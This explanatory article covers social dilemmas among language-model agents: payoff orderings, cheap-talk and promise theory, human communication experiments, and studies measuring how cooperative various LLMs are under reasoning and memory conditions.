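# Social dilemmas among AI agents that communicate in natural language

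## What is a social dilemma, and when do agents that talk face one?

In a social dilemma, each party has a reason to act selfishly, either because it gains by doing so or because it fears that others will exploit it if it doesn't, but everyone ends up worse off if they all act that way. In overfishing, for example, each boat earns more from a bigger catch, but if every boat takes one, the fish run out. Social dilemmas can also arise among AI agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, often on behalf of a person or a company. Many of these agents now run on large language models, which read and write ordinary text, so they can discuss the situation with each other before they act. Whether the discussion helps depends a good deal on which dilemma they face. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a compact way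 to distinguish these dilemmas.

### Two players, four payoffs

The smallest case has two players. Each either cooperates, choosing the action that serves the pair, or defects, choosing the action that serves itself at the other's expense. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The order of these four numbers decides what kind of game it is. Here are the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 in three different arrangements:

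| Game | T | R | P | S | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T > R > P > S |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | R > T > P > S |
| Snowdrift (chicken) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | T > R > S > P |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for the player either way, so two players who reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. A player who switched alone to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, even though it is better for both players than mutual defection, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting alone.

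In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A player whose partner cooperates gets 5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so there is no temptation to defect. But a player who cooperates alone gets nothing, while two players who defect get 1 each. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and a player's better choice depends on how likely they think the other is to cooperate. If that probability is p, cooperating earns 5p on average and defecting earns 1 + 2p, so cooperating is better when p exceeds one third.

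In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow and either can dig. Sitting in the car while the other digs is best (5), but digging alone (1) beats staying stuck (0). The equilibria without randomising are the two in which one player digs and the other does not. The threshold is again one third, but here cooperating pays only if the partner's probability of cooperating is below it. Lorè and Heydari (2024) point out in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* that the stag hunt and the snowdrift game each have a further equilibrium in which players randomise. With these payoffs, each player would cooperate one time in three.

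A message that changes a player's belief about its partner can change the player's best choice in a stag hunt or a snowdrift game, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is best whatever the player believes.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, formally define a game of this sort as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), better than being exploited (R > S), and better than taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Players must also have at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, snowdrift has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear. The snowdrift numbers above narrowly fail the third condition, since 2R and T + S both equal 6. Leibo and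 colleagues' version meets it because the temptation is 4 instead of 5. Lorè and Heydari use a looser rule, which requires the smaller of T and R to exceed the larger of P and S, so a snowdrift game with a temptation of 5 qualifies.

That looser rule allows one more arrangement, with R = 5, T = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. Cooperating is then best for both the player and the pair, whatever the partner does. Lorè and Heydari call this game the prisoner's delight and describe it as an anti-dilemma. It is a useful control in experiments because a model that defects has probably misread the payoffs.

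### More than two players

The usual model for larger groups is the public goods game. Suppose four players hold 10 tokens each and may put them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes all 10 tokens, the pot of 40 grows to 64 and each player ends with 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute and one does not, the pot of 30 grows to 48 and each player receives 12. The contributors then end with 12 each, while the free-rider, who kept the original 10, ends with 22.

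Each token put in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, of which the contributor gets back 0.4, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. The same conflict exists whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players. For a fixed multiplier, it sharpens as the group grows. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the multiplier at 2 and varies the group from 4 players to 256. A contributor gets back half of what it puts in when there are 4 players, and less than a hundredth when there are 256. The study measures success by the sum of all players' payoffs, usually called collective welfare. In the earlier four-player example, with a multiplier of 1.6, collective welfare is 64 when everyone contributes fully, 58 with one free-rider and 40 when no one contributes.

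In a commons dilemma, or common-pool resource game, several users take from a limited stock, whereas players in a public goods game give to a shared pool. Whatever one user takes is gone for the others, and the stock grows back only if enough of it remains. Under the exact rules given by Willis and colleagues, in a game with four players and a starting stock of 16, a restrained player takes an eighth of the stock each round and a greedy one takes a quarter. If all four are restrained, they take 8 in total, the remaining 8 grows back to 16, and each player collects 40 over 20 rounds. If all four are greedy in the first round, each takes 4, the stock is empty, and nobody gets anything again. If one player is always greedy and the other three are always restrained, the greedy player collects about 46 and the others about 23 each. The stock falls to less than half its starting level but never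 quite collapses.

The stock carries over from round to round, so the damage from defecting comes later than the gain. Dilemmas that unfold over many steps also pose distinct problems for agents that learn. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses a more realistic commons, in which four language-model agents play electricity users who have surplus power by day and need more at night. Each can store energy privately, add to a shared reserve, draw on the reserve or cut its own demand. Each has instructions to keep its own supply running but no explicit instructions to look after the reserve.

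### Why dilemmas need mixed motives

Researchers classify multi-agent environments by how far the agents' interests agree. In a purely cooperative environment, any gain for one agent is a gain for all, while in a purely competitive one, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, where interests partly agree and partly conflict.

A purely competitive game cannot be a social dilemma, because the players cannot all lose. If the payoffs always add up to the same total, two players with symmetric payoffs get the same from mutual cooperation (R) as from mutual defection (P), so the condition R > P is not met.

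Purely cooperative environments go wrong in another way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a broad 2025 survey of how systems of many agents fail, includes an experiment with two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving rules for letting emergency vehicles pass (pull right) and the other on Indian ones (pull left). Together they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Nobody was being selfish. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also has the remedy: where interests coincide, one agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since the speaker has no reason to lie. (A game with R = 3, P = 1 and T = S = 0 does pass the formal test of Leibo and colleagues, by way of fear. But a defector there loses exactly as much as the cooperator, so the fear is of a mismatch and not of exploitation.)

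The same software can face a social dilemma or not, depending on whom it works for. A company that sets five agents to work on one project has, more or less, a team. Five agents that each serve a different customer have mixed motives. This is true even if every agent is perfectly loyal to its own user, because a loyal agent takes on its user's conflicts with the other users. Most tests of multi-agent systems so far have covered the team case, as the related-work survey in *Worse Together* (2026) notes.

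Mixed motives were slow to become a main concern of machine learning. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) traces the sorting of environments by motive to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960, but the famous successes of game-playing AI were in chess, Go and poker, which are games of pure conflict. Some researchers did study simple two-choice dilemmas with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents in a shared environment learn from the rewards they get. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues extended this work to dilemmas that unfold over many steps. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) then argued that the field had its emphasis wrong. Of the 144 distinct games that two players with two actions each can face, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet a rough keyword count found that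 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. The paper listed communication and commitment among the abilities that agents would need. A $15 million foundation to fund such work followed, according to a summary, also titled *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

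### How a language agent plays

A language agent is a large language model that reads the situation as text, sends messages and chooses actions. It needs ordinary code around it, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the harness has to supply everything the model needs with each call.

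In a typical round, the harness writes a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and the history of play so far. If the experiment allows conversation, the harness requests a message from each agent and copies it into the other agents' prompts. It then requests a decision from each agent and searches the reply for a permitted action. In the three-player public goods game of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), the permitted actions are "Contribute" and "Keep". Finally, the harness calculates the payoffs, adds them to the history and starts the next round.

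Experiments differ in which words agents see and when. Lorè and Heydari allowed no messages. The model received one prompt that set a scene, such as a meeting between two chief executives, and another that gave the payoffs, and it answered once. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), two models each decide how much of $100 to put in a pot that is multiplied by 1.3. After each of five rounds, each model sees the other's contribution and reasoning, so the reasoning can affect only later rounds. One model put in $50 and wrote that it wanted to profit from the multiplier without suffering if the other gave little. In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Hao, Ding and colleagues treat messages sent before the choice as signals that let players share information or align their expectations, but note that these signals can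 also mislead.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to say and do, given what it has seen. For a language agent, the model's parameters (the numbers fixed in training) and the prompt together determine that rule. Willis and colleagues ask a model to describe a strategy in plain language and have the same model turn the description into a program that plays the game. A developer can then read the policy before anyone uses it.

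Researchers study such policies in two ways. One is to prompt a finished model, whose parameters stay fixed, so any adaptation happens within the text. The other is to train the model, or a simpler agent, by reinforcement learning. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The two are easy to confuse because both involve points, but a prompt that offers 5 points for defecting only describes a reward. How much the description affects the model's choices depends on its earlier training and on the rest of the prompt. Prompting experiments therefore measure the habits a model already has, while training experiments show what a given set of incentives produces.

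### An everyday case

Willis and colleagues describe a dilemma that can arise outside the laboratory. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to the same online service, which can handle only so many at a time. An assistant that sends as many as it can finishes its own user's job sooner, but if too many assistants do this, the service slows down for everyone. In a similar real case, programs collecting training data for language models competed so hard to download from small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down.

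In the case Willis and colleagues describe, the assistants are anonymous and cannot negotiate. If the service gave them a channel to communicate, one assistant could propose a limit of ten requests a minute and the others could agree to it. The proposal would be what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning messages that don't bind anyone or change the payoffs. An assistant that agreed to ten would therefore still serve its user better by sending twenty.

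## Can a promise that binds nobody change what players do?

An agreement that an assistant can break without penalty may still affect what the players do. A listener can act differently after hearing a promise, and that changes what the players get. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the theory for economists, call it a verbal confusion to conclude that such an agreement is worthless. A listener who believes something false will probably choose badly, and if the two players have enough interests in common, the bad choice hurts the speaker as well. In that case even a selfish speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

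### When talk carries information

In the simplest case, one player knows something that the other needs to know. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who doesn't know and can offer her a demanding job or an undemanding one. The employer wants to match the job to her ability. If the applicant is also happier in the job that fits, she reports her ability truthfully, the employer believes her and both gain. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from her report, because she would always claim high ability.

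*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case between these extremes, where the sender wants to exaggerate slightly. Vague reports can remain credible, but precise ones cannot, because the sender would inflate every figure, the receiver would discount for it, and the sender would inflate more.

Suppose the applicant's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she wants the employer to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is. She can say "low", which the employer takes to mean below 0.3, or "high", which means above 0.3. The employer's best estimate is then 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An applicant with an ability of 0.2 wants the employer to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "low". An applicant at exactly 0.3 wants the employer to believe 0.4, which is halfway between the two estimates, so she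 has no preference. Applicants above 0.3 prefer "high". Nobody gains by lying, because the only way to exaggerate is to say "high", and that raises the employer's estimate too far to benefit anyone below 0.3.

In this example an equilibrium can have at most two categories. If the applicant wanted to exaggerate by only 0.05, it could have three, and if she wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, her message would tell the employer nothing. Crawford and Sobel's general result is that talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in part of the original proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

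However well the players' interests agree, all of these games also have a babbling equilibrium, in which talk has no effect. If the employer ignores whatever the applicant says, she may as well say anything, and if her words have no connection with the truth, the employer is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin consider this equilibrium absurd as a prediction when the speaker has no reason to lie, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Because their argument depends on a shared language, it fits agents that converse in English better than agents that can exchange only arbitrary signals.

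### Two tests of a promise

In a social dilemma, players mostly talk about what they are going to do. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such a message. It is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not otherwise.

Suppose two colleagues want to eat together and can choose among three equally good restaurants. One solves the problem by saying, "I'm off to the second one." The message is self-committing because, if the other believes it and goes there, the speaker wants to go there too. It is also self-signalling, because a speaker who was going elsewhere would not want the colleague to believe it.

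Even a slight conflict of interest makes coordination harder. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) studies firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and shows that talk can then bring about some coordination but never complete coordination. A couple choosing between the opera and a prize fight face the same difficulty. Each gets 2 if they go together to that person's favourite, 1 if they go together to the other's, and 0 if they go separately. In the symmetric equilibrium without talk, each goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time, so they meet 44% of the time and average 0.67 each.

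Suppose both players announce a plan at the same moment, carry out the plans if they match, and otherwise go back to guessing. In the new symmetric equilibrium, each announces their own favourite four times in five. They meet 62% of the time and average 0.93 each, which is an improvement but well below the 1.5 they would average by tossing a coin for the venue. In the snowdrift game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same procedure does not help. A driver who gives way and digs gets 1, while one who refuses averages 1.67 when both return to random play, so both announce that they are staying in the car.

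In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not self-committing, because a player gains by breaking it even if their partner believes it. It is also not self-signalling, because every player wants their partner to cooperate and would make the promise regardless of their own plans.

### Aumann's objection

The stag hunt looks more promising. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, so "I will hunt the stag" is self-committing. But the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the message can still be worthless, using a stag hunt with these payoffs:

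| Own choice | Partner hunts the stag | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt the stag | 9 | 0 |
| Play safe | 8 | 7 |

If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting earns 9p on average and playing safe earns 7 + p, so hunting is better only when p is above seven eighths. A player therefore needs a lot of reassurance before hunting, but the partner's promise to hunt provides none. A partner who plans to play safe gets 8 if the player hunts and 7 if the player doesn't, so they want the player to hunt and will say "I will hunt the stag", just as a partner who plans to hunt would.

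The objection holds in any stag hunt where the temptation T is greater than the punishment P, such as one with T = 3 and P = 1. It doesn't apply if a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, because a player who plans to catch hares then has no reason to mislead anyone.

Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still help. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann is right if players choose an action before choosing their words, but that the matter is less clear if they speak first.

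Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's objection on 160 people in Manchester. In both of their games, the risky choice paid each player 1,000 points if both made it and nothing to a player who made it alone. The safe choice always paid 800 in one game. In the other it paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not, so the objection applied. Everyone played ten rounds, each against a different opponent, and in half the sessions both players announced their intentions before choosing.

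Most people announced the risky choice in both games. When both players had announced it, over 96% of choices were risky in the fixed-800 game, but fewer than half were in the Aumann-style game. Talk raised the share of pairs in which both players took the risk from 2% to 70% in the fixed-800 game, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in the Aumann-style game. In the Aumann-style game, it also raised the share of pairs who made different choices, the worst result for the pair, from 27% to 47%.

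*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) reports nearly the opposite result from three stag hunts, played in Barcelona, to which the objection applies. Only one player in each pair sent a message, on paper. When senders announced that they would take the risk, receivers took it too 94% of the time. Both players took it in 86% of all pairs, compared with less than 20% without messages. Charness then made senders commit to an action before writing the message, and told receivers about this order. With the same payoffs, announcing the risky choice now led to that choice only about half the time, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages.

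So Farrell's guess about the order was a good one. The gap between Manchester and Barcelona is harder to explain. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that a mark on paper may seem more sincere than a key press, or that the Barcelona students may have expected more of each other. Language agents usually send messages before they act, the order that worked in Barcelona, but both players send them, as in Manchester.

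### What repetition adds

If the players will meet again, a promise to cooperate can become self-committing even in a prisoner's dilemma. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much a player values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It can reflect impatience or the probability that there will be another round.

A player using the grim-trigger strategy cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects forever. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two such players each get

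3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 in the current round and 1 in every later round, because the partner never cooperates again. That comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least one half. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), the gain from one betrayal divided by the difference between the payoffs for betraying a cooperator and for mutual defection. If δ is the probability of another round, an even chance each time is just enough. The players must not know which round is the last. If they do, both defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and by the same reasoning they defect in every round.

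Under grim trigger, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, is more forgiving. A partner can therefore defect once, take the punishment and return to cooperation, collecting 5 and then 0 instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. To deter this, 3 + 3δ must be at least 5, so δ must be at least two thirds. Accidents also damage cooperation under tit-for-tat, though less than under grim trigger. After a single slip, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average about 2.5 a round in a long game, compared with 3 before the slip and 1 under grim trigger.

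Repetition makes cooperation possible without making it certain, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. Suppose each player picks one of the two strategies at the start and δ is three quarters. The totals over the whole game are then:

| Own strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Grim trigger is the better choice if the partner plays it with a probability above one fifth, so a little reassurance may be enough. But Aumann's objection applies here too. A player who intends to defect throughout gets 8 against grim trigger and 4 against another defector, and so has a reason to promise cooperation. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut output to raise prices. The firm that proposes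 this gains if its rival cuts output for even one round, whether or not it means to cheat.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small language models play repeated games without telling them the number of rounds. The share of cooperative choices was 18 to 23 percentage points higher with messages than without, depending on the game.

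The effect of a non-binding promise also depends on who meets whom. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, simulated 2,500 simple agents that could signal an intention to cooperate before playing a form of prisoner's dilemma. The agents tended to copy the strategies of others who had earned more. When every agent could meet every other, cooperation failed completely unless agents occasionally adopted strategies at random, and even then it barely rose. When each agent played with only about four neighbours, cooperators could form clusters and survive. They did best when roughly one strategy update in a thousand was random, which broke up entrenched groups of defectors.

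### What people do

After talking, people cooperate far more than the theory of selfish players predicts, even in one-shot games. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) report that earlier reviews, including David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), found that meeting and talking raised cooperation by an average of 40 percentage points. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 results and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations, which is large by psychology's usual standards. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, the kind that language agents send. It was also bigger in larger groups. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) found that talking also helped groups that shared a commons, even when nobody could enforce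 their agreements.

Bare announcements have much less effect. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma in Barcelona in which one player in each pair could tick a box to announce a choice. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time, but only 10% of all choices were cooperative. *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) reviews three experiments in which players could only state how much they intended to contribute to a public good. None found any gain over silence, and in one, contributions fell. The benefit seems to come from free conversation, where people can give reasons, ask questions and make promises in their own words.

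### Why talk works on people

One explanation is that players in these experiments care about more than the money. Suppose a player feels guilty about betraying a partner who cooperated, and the guilt takes away 2.5 points. The temptation payoff then drops from 5 to 2.5, below the 3 for mutual cooperation, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Such a player cooperates if they expect the partner to cooperate, and talking can lead them to expect it. Suppose instead that the player feels guilty about breaking a promise, and this guilt takes away 2.5 points whatever the partner does. Defecting after a promise then pays 2.5 if the partner cooperates and −1.5 if the partner defects, while cooperating pays 3 or 0, so a player who has promised does better by cooperating whatever they expect. Conversation may also create a sense of belonging to a group, which makes people care more about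 each other's payoffs. In that case, even talk unrelated to the game should help.

He and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a prisoner's dilemma that pairs of students in Amsterdam played once. The game paid 8 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, and 12 and 0 when only one defected. The treatments differed in what happened before the choice:

| Before choosing | Share who cooperated |
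|---|---|
| No meeting | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | 24% |
| Two minutes of talk, without promises | 43% |
| Two minutes of free talk | 77% |

Seeing the partner made almost no difference to cooperation, which suggests that knowing whom one would harm is not enough. Talking without promises increased cooperation, and unrestricted talk increased it much more. Of the 49 students who made a clear promise, 43 kept it, while only 3 of the 13 who promised nothing cooperated.

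The students also estimated how likely their partners were to cooperate. Among students equally confident in their partners, those who could make promises cooperated more often. He and colleagues used this difference to estimate that commitment accounted for 26% of the total effect. They attributed the other 74% to judging the partner, since many people are willing to cooperate with someone they expect to cooperate. The students judged their partners fairly well. After free talk, they rated partners who cooperated as 37 percentage points more likely to do so, on average, than partners who defected.

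The 26% probably understates how much promises matter, because a promise is also one of the best clues to what a partner will do. Allowing promises raised cooperation by 34 of the total 56 points. But promises may reveal who is trustworthy more than they change behaviour. He and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Ismayilov and Potters in which people tended to keep their promises even when they knew the message had never reached the other player. The split also assumes that expectations drive choices, but He and colleagues acknowledge that a student who had decided to defect might have reported a low opinion of the partner as an excuse.

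Hoenow and Pourviseh, by contrast, found that expectations did not explain why talking raised contributions in a one-shot public goods game with 216 villagers in northern Namibia. The villagers played in groups of four with 10 coins each, and the game doubled whatever they contributed. Those who had not talked gave 3.31 coins on average, those who had discussed farming before they heard about the game gave 4.14, and those who had discussed the game itself gave 5.46. Villagers who had talked predicted almost the same contributions from their neighbours as those who had not. Talking about the game also helped people understand it, but better understanding did not explain the higher contributions either.

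The gain after a conversation about farming supports the group explanation, especially because it appeared mainly among people who were not already friends or family. But earlier laboratory studies of unrelated talk mostly found little or no effect. Hoenow and Pourviseh favour promise-keeping as the explanation for the larger gain after discussing the game, since it can raise contributions without changing what anyone expects of others. They have no direct evidence of promises because they deliberately let the groups talk in private.

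The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The Amsterdam students were mostly strangers, and they learned a good deal about whether to trust each other from two minutes of conversation. The villagers had known each other for years and had less to learn. Promise-keeping could have played a part in both places, but it depends on a reluctance to break one's word. A selfish player in the theory doesn't have that reluctance, and a language model has it only if its training or its prompt put it there.

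## How cooperative are language models to begin with?

A language agent that keeps a promise to cooperate may do so because it promised, or it might have cooperated anyway. To tell which, an experimenter has to know how the model plays when it sees only the payoffs and the history of the game. This baseline also limits how much messages can increase cooperation, because a model that always cooperates without them cannot cooperate more.

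### Early results

Early tests found a good deal of cooperation. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Overall, the models cooperated at least as much as people typically do. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated. The models' instructions were to earn as many points as possible in the long run. Constant defection earns the most against an opponent that doesn't react, but the models could not know at the start that they faced one, so some of their cooperation may have been a sensible opening.

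Fontana and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game by asking them about the rules, past moves and current scores. Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%. Llama 2 did much worse on questions that required counting when an earlier prompt left out the running totals, so an apparent strategy in a less careful experiment may be the result of arithmetic errors.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 kept defecting against a scripted partner that defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game. GPT-4 also did badly at the repeated Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different options, and the fair solution is to take turns. According to van Duijn and colleagues, GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate but did not act on the prediction.

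### How much models differ

Among later models the differences are so large that an average over them means little. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Cooperation ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but the comparison is loose, because the models knew that they would meet the same partner for ten rounds. They also faced different opponents. The most capable models played only against scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the cheaper ones also played each other. It is therefore more informative to look at what a model does after each kind of move by its partner:

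| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Cooperates in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its partner does, so its opponents cannot explain its low score.

In the last round of a repeated game, nobody can punish a defection, and people's cooperation rate usually drops to between 10% and 20%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from above 54% in round nine to zero in round ten, while Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time. Affonso suggests that training may have made cooperation an end in itself for Opus, but concedes that the model may not reason backwards from the last round.

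A model's successor may cooperate much more or much less. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. The drop did not extend to all of OpenAI's models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Affonso ran each match-up only once for the most capable models, so their exact figures are rough, but gaps of 50 points are too large to be explained by this.

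### Reasoning

Some of these differences may come from reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared such models with ordinary ones in a public goods game. Seven copies of the same model each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6. In every round, the agents could choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that option. They could not send messages.

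Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and in 69% of cases it gave five tokens or fewer, which the study counts as free-riding. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, rising from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Since o1-mini and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides reasoning, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

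For that, the same model has to play both ways. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, asked seven models either to decide at once or to reason first, and also varied how many past rounds the models could see. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time, and their instructions were to maximise their total payoff in the long run. Apart from the prisoner's dilemma, the games included a three-player public goods game and a two-player trust game in which mutual cooperation pays 10 each and mutual defection 4. Some of the cooperation rates were:

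| Model and game | Reasoning first? | No past rounds visible | One round | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | No | 87.0% | 99.1% | 25.3% |
| | Yes | 47.4% | 99.1% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, prisoner's dilemma | No | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| | Yes | 2.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Yes | 8.2% | 0% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | No | 0% | 100% | 100% |
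| | Yes | 0.2% | 100% | 6.9% |

Reasoning had its clearest effect in the prisoner's dilemma when the models could not see any past rounds. All seven models then cooperated less if they reasoned first, and Gemma went from nearly always cooperating to nearly always defecting. Defecting is the right choice by the standard theory, because without memory each round is in effect a one-shot game. When the models could see one past round, which made tit-for-tat possible, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time.

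With 80 rounds visible, reasoning often reduced cooperation, most of all for Llama in the trust game. But in the public goods game, Gemma cooperated about half the time with reasoning and never without it. Whether reasoning leads to free-riding therefore depends on the model, the game and what the model has to reason about.

### Memory

Liu and colleagues found that a short memory helped cooperation, as the theory of repeated games predicts, but a longer one reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The effect was mildest in the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven models almost always cooperated at every memory length above zero, and the collapse of GPT-OSS-20B was unusual. In the public goods game, the cooperation rate of the larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% when it could see two rounds to 4% when it could see 80. The model used reasoning in both cases.

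In Liu and colleagues' explanation, an agent occasionally makes a stray defection and its partner retaliates. Both moves stay in the prompt for as long as the memory lasts. An agent that sees only two rounds soon loses the record of the exchange, but one that sees 80 keeps rereading it, along with each new retaliation.

A further trust-game experiment kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, to check that the problem was the content of the record and not its length. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, which supports that explanation. The original behaviour was not foolish, though, because an agent that reads about 80 rounds of defection has good evidence that its partner will defect again. The problem arises because two copies of a model each give the other that evidence.

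Liu and colleagues also retrained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to later rounds. Its cooperation in the public goods game with 80 rounds visible rose from 50% to nearly 100%, and it improved in three games the examples did not cover. The team chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so some of the gain may come from the model simply learning to cooperate.

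### When helping costs nothing

In all of these games a player can gain by defecting, so a model that defects may only be following the payoffs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that incentive, so its setting is not a social dilemma. Ten copies of a model work as a team for 20 rounds, with instructions to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Each agent starts with some of 100 pieces of information and has two tasks open at a time, each of which requires four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request pieces and send them, and the sender gives up nothing because it keeps a copy. An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it completes, so helping another agent neither raises nor lowers its own revenue.

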